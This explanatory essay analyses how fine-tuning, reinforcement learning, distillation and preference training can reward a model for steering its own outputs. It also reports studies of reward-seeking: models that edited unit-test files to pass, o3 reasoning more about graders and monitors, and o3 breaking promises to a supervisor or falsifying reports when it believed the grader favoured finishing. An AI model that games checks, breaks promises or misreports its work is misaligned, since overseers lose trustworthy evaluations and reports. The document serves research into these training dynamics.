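Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers uses the same loss as pretraining, and the answers exist before training starts, so the argument about a fixed corpus applies unchanged.

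The property also holds if the developer keeps only the best human-written answers. Suppose people who open a proof by induction finish it more often than people who try something else, and the developer keeps only finished proofs. Induction will then be more common in the training data than in all the attempts people made, and the model will learn to open with it at that higher rate. But the rate is higher because of people's success with induction. The data would be the same if the model were hopeless at it, so training doesn't favour openings that suit the model's own abilities.

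A stronger model, the teacher, can supply the answers instead. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this off-policy distillation. Training minimizes the average mismatch between the teacher's probabilities and those of the model being trained, the student, over contexts the teacher wrote. The student can't influence those contexts, so training doesn't reward it for steering. It could still learn to steer by imitating the teacher, if reinforcement learning had taught the teacher to do so.

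### Scoring the whole answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from. With GRPO, a widely used method, it writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. In its simplest form, the update follows this direction for answer i:

(rᵢ − average reward of the group) × Σ_t ∇log p_θ(y_t | prompt, y_<t)

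The score-function term appears again here. Every token in an answer gets the same multiplier, so the first word of a correct answer becomes more likely because of how the answer ended.

Suppose a model opens 30 percent of its answers to some algebra problems with substitution and 70 percent with elimination, as people do. It gets 90 percent of the substitution answers right and 50 percent of the elimination answers. The average reward is 0.62, so the multiplier averages +0.28 for substitution and −0.12 for elimination. Training on this reward will push the share of substitution towards 100 percent, whereas fine-tuning on human answers would have left it at 30 percent.

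Training here rewards steering, because it favours an opening for its effect on what the model will have to write next. This steering is harmless, and developers want it from a model that solves problems. The model can also earn the reward by habitually opening with substitution, without working out the effects each time. Reinforcement learning rewards predictable text only if it helps the score, for instance because the model makes fewer mistakes in it.

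How far ahead the reward reaches depends on what the developer scores. If each example is one prompt and one answer, credit stops at the end of the answer, and the model gains nothing from making the user's next message easier to handle. If the developer scores whole conversations, an early reply also gets credit for the user messages that follow from it. A model could then raise its score by asking a useful question, or by persuading the user to expect less. For an agent, which uses tools to carry out a long task, credit can cover everything up to the end of the task, including files that the agent changes and later depends on.

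*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples of what this can lead to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded solutions that passed unit tests, which are short programs that check the code. Both models learned to earn the reward by editing the test files, which changed the checks that their code would then face.

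The gradient does not reinforce effects that occur after the task ends. Such effects could still matter if files or users carried over from one task to the next, or if developers selected models by their long-run results, as the copying program did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers

A developer can also sample answers from the model, throw out the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. This fine-tuning uses ordinary teacher forcing, but the first update is also a reinforcement learning update.

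To see this, let θ₀ be the weights of the model that wrote the samples, and let R(y) be 1 if the developer keeps text y and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning lowers

F(θ) = −E_{y∼p_θ₀}[ R(y) log p_θ(y) ]

At the start of fine-tuning θ equals θ₀, and the gradient is

∇F = −E_{y∼p_θ}[ R(y) ∇log p_θ(y) ] = −∇ E_{y∼p_θ}[ R(y) ]

The last expression is the gradient of the pass rate, the share of texts that pass the filter, with the filter's result for each text held fixed. A step that lowers the fine-tuning loss is therefore a policy-gradient step that raises the pass rate. After that step, the samples come from a slightly older version of the model, so the match is no longer exact unless the developer samples again.

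Suppose a model is trained on the two-token corpus, in which A has one possible continuation and B has eight equally likely ones. The developer has no answer key, so a program draws the continuation twice and keeps the text only if the two draws match. Every text that begins with A passes, but only one in eight of those that begin with B does.

| Round | P(A) before | Share of texts kept | P(A) after fine-tuning |
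|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 56% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.998 |

Each round multiplies the odds of A by eight, assuming the model fits the remaining texts perfectly. Although nobody specified that texts should begin with A, the filter favours those texts because they are easier to continue, so the model moves towards the text it can predict best. The eight tokens after B stay equally likely only because they start out exactly equal. If one were slightly more common, its draws would match more often, and each round would increase its lead.

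The equation holds when we calculate the slope both ways. If q is the probability of A, the share of texts that pass is q + (1 − q)/8, so its slope with respect to q is 7/8. In the fine-tuning gradient, texts beginning with A contribute q × 1/q = 1 and texts beginning with B contribute −(1 − q)/8 × 1/(1 − q) = −1/8, for the same total of 7/8.

Without the filter, R(y) would be 1 for every text and the average gradient would be zero, so the model would stay at 0.50 apart from sampling noise. If the developer instead applied the same test once to a fixed human corpus, the model would learn to write A 89 percent of the time. Further rounds of training wouldn't raise that figure, because the model's shift towards A wouldn't change the corpus.

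The text's independence from the model kept pretraining from rewarding steering. Teacher forcing alone guarantees only that each context consists of tokens from the training text. When the model wrote that text and a filter selected it by how it ended, the remaining tokens are the ones that led to endings that passed the filter.

Højmark and colleagues used a method of this kind to build test models with known loyalties. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act on behalf of one party, such as its users or the program that grades it. They kept only the runs whose final action suited that party, had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and fine-tuned on the result. Because of the added instruction and the rewriting, the first update wasn't exactly a policy-gradient step. But how a run ended still determined whether everything the model did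 early in that run stayed in the training data.

### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher gives its own probabilities at every position. The purpose is to remove exposure bias. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

E_{s∼student} [ KL( student(·|s) ‖ teacher(·|s) ) ]

where s is a context that the student wrote. The student's weights affect both the mismatch in a context and which contexts arise, so the formula alone doesn't settle whether the training rewards steering. It depends on whether the gradient passes through the sampling.

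If the program treats the sampled text as fixed, as MIRROR does, nothing rewards the student for writing text that is easy to continue. Some programs instead give each sampled token a reward based on how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. If each token is credited only with its own reward, the average update is the same as with fixed text.

With the full gradient, a token also gets credit for the mismatches that come after it. Suppose the teacher begins with A half the time and with B otherwise. The student can copy the teacher perfectly after A, but always has a mismatch of one bit after B. With fixed contexts, the student's best probability for A is 0.50 and the total mismatch is 0.50 bits. With the full gradient, the best probability is 0.67, and the total falls to 0.42 bits because the student produces B, the context it handles badly, less often. If the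 student could match the teacher everywhere, both versions would settle at 0.50.

Wang and colleagues found that in on-policy distillation, the teacher gives poor guidance when it has to continue the student's flawed reasoning, and mostly lowers the probability of whatever the student wrote. Their method stops the student when the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, goes back to the last sound step, has the teacher write a correction from there, and joins the correction to the student's text. Fine-tuning on the results improved reasoning scores by about 3 percent on average. Whether a method like this rewards steering depends on whether a program afterwards discards the texts that end badly.

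### Pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, has the loss

−log σ( β [ log( p_θ(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p_θ(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and β controls how far the model moves from p₀. The loss adds up the log-probabilities of each whole answer before comparing the two, so an opening token gets credit for the answer it belongs to, even though the loss looks like supervised learning on a fixed set of texts. If the model wrote both answers, the first update is once more a policy-gradient step, whose reward is how often an answer beats another of the model's answers.

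Suppose people compare texts from the two-token corpus and prefer one beginning with A to one beginning with B eight times out of nine. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when the model begins with A 89 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the loss is lowest when it does so 98 percent of the time.

With enough preference pairs, the lowest-loss model gives an opening more probability if p₀'s own continuations of that opening tend to win. That model is the same whether people, other models or the model itself wrote the pairs, so using independent text doesn't preserve the property. A fixed set of preferences does limit the effect, because it gives the training a fixed end point. Online versions sample new pairs from the updated model, so the target can keep moving.

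### Reinforcement during pretraining

Pretraining can also reward a model for writing tokens that make later ones easier to predict. In Quiet-STaR (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write a short hidden thought at each position in ordinary text, then predict the text that came next. Reinforcement learning rewarded the thoughts that made the real continuation more probable. That continuation came from the corpus, so a thought couldn't make the text itself simpler and could help only by containing useful information.

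Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* and score text that the model writes in place of the corpus. They cut each document into 128-token pieces. For each piece, the candidates to follow the preceding text are the original, a rewrite by a stronger model and several attempts by the model in training. A judge, also a stronger model, rates the candidates for quality, safety or factual accuracy.

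The researchers used the ratings in two ways. One was to fine-tune on the best candidate, which is filtered self-training when that candidate is the model's own attempt. The other was to apply DPO to the best and worst candidates. Early in training, the model's attempts are poor, so the original or the rewrite is usually rated best. With DPO, an attempt rated worst can still affect the update, because the loss lowers the probability of an opening that was followed by a bad continuation. Fine-tuning on the winner of a comparison between only the original and the rewrite would not reward steering.

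The reward reaches at most 128 tokens ahead, because the next piece again follows the real document. Within that distance, a model could learn to open with sentences it finds easy to continue coherently. Tan and colleagues did not test for this. They continued the pretraining of a model with 1.4 billion weights and report relative improvements over standard pretraining of 36.2 percent in factual accuracy and 18.5 percent in safety. The judge preferred the model's writing in up to 86.3 percent of comparisons. These gains give developers a reason to adopt the method, but they could no longer be certain that pretraining never rewarded the base model for steering.

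### Does staying close to the base model help?

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model they started with. Training then maximises

E_{y∼p}[ r(y) ] − β KL( p ‖ p₀ )

and the best model is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

DPO has the same end point. The reward still applies to whole texts, so early tokens get credit for what follows them. The penalty limits how much the model can change in response.

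In the two-token corpus, let the reward be the chance that a second draw matches, fixed at 1 after A and 1/8 after B. For any reward between 0 and 1, the best model can't make a text more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was before fine-tuning.

| β | Best P(A) | Most that any text's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 7.4 times |
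| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 22,000 times |

A strong penalty therefore protects against outputs the original model would almost never produce. But it doesn't restore the property, because P(A) moves away from 0.50 at every setting.

A small average divergence from the base model doesn't rule out a large change in behavior, because the change can be concentrated in a few decisive tokens. Suppose a single word determines how a 1,000-token answer goes, and training raises its probability from 1 to 50 percent while leaving the predictions at every other position unchanged. The divergence is 1.6 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0016 per token.

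### What reinforcement learning has produced

Reinforcement learning can also spread habits that the reward doesn't mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait of a text, and ω the factor by which an update changes the text's probability. If the trait score of each text is fixed, then

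change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

In the first round of the filtering example, the trait is beginning with A. ω is 1.78 for texts that begin with A and 0.22 for the rest. The covariance between ω and the trait is 0.39, which equals the rise in the share of texts that begin with A, from 0.50 to 0.89.

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Each question had four options, so a weak model earned more reward by copying these suggestions than by guessing. The equation matched the measured changes closely, but it is true by definition and doesn't explain why a trait and the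 reward go together. Training could strengthen a tendency to write easily predicted text in the same way if that tendency accompanied correct answers.

Fine-tuning may also produce a model that thinks about the reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

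OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces such reasoning through part of the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about graders and monitors, including in settings where its reasoning hardly grew longer. In one test that the researchers examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended near where it started, despite the increase in such reasoning.

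A model's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how models behave, so the models had no examples to imitate. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants it too.

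The copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The table shows how often versions of o3 from early and late in the same training run broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

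A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced similar results. The researchers also used harmless style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four versions of o3, the influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training, while responses to conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Redwood's test-editing models also showed this effect. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

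These results are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on the reward it expects from them. They don't show a model steering towards text that is easier to predict. A model might also follow the grader's preferences without aiming at reward. It could infer that a model trained by such a grader would write that way, then write what it expects of itself. In some examples, the late model weighs the grader against leadership in its reasoning and openly chooses the grader, but the researchers picked those examples by hand.

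The rising trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The increase in o3 is well measured, but it is not yet known how general it is.

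Models might differ because some had more varied training than others. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such arguments against data.

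A hypothetical example shows how the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose each update doubles the weight of whatever strategy earned the reward, and training lasts 20 updates. With one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward both double 20 times, so neither gains on the other. With 20 kinds of task and one update on each, each trick doubles once while the general strategy doubles 20 times, gaining on each trick by a factor of about 520,000. The o3 and Olmo experiments can't test this prediction because each compared early and late versions of one model. Testing it would take several runs with the same amount of training but more or fewer kinds of task.
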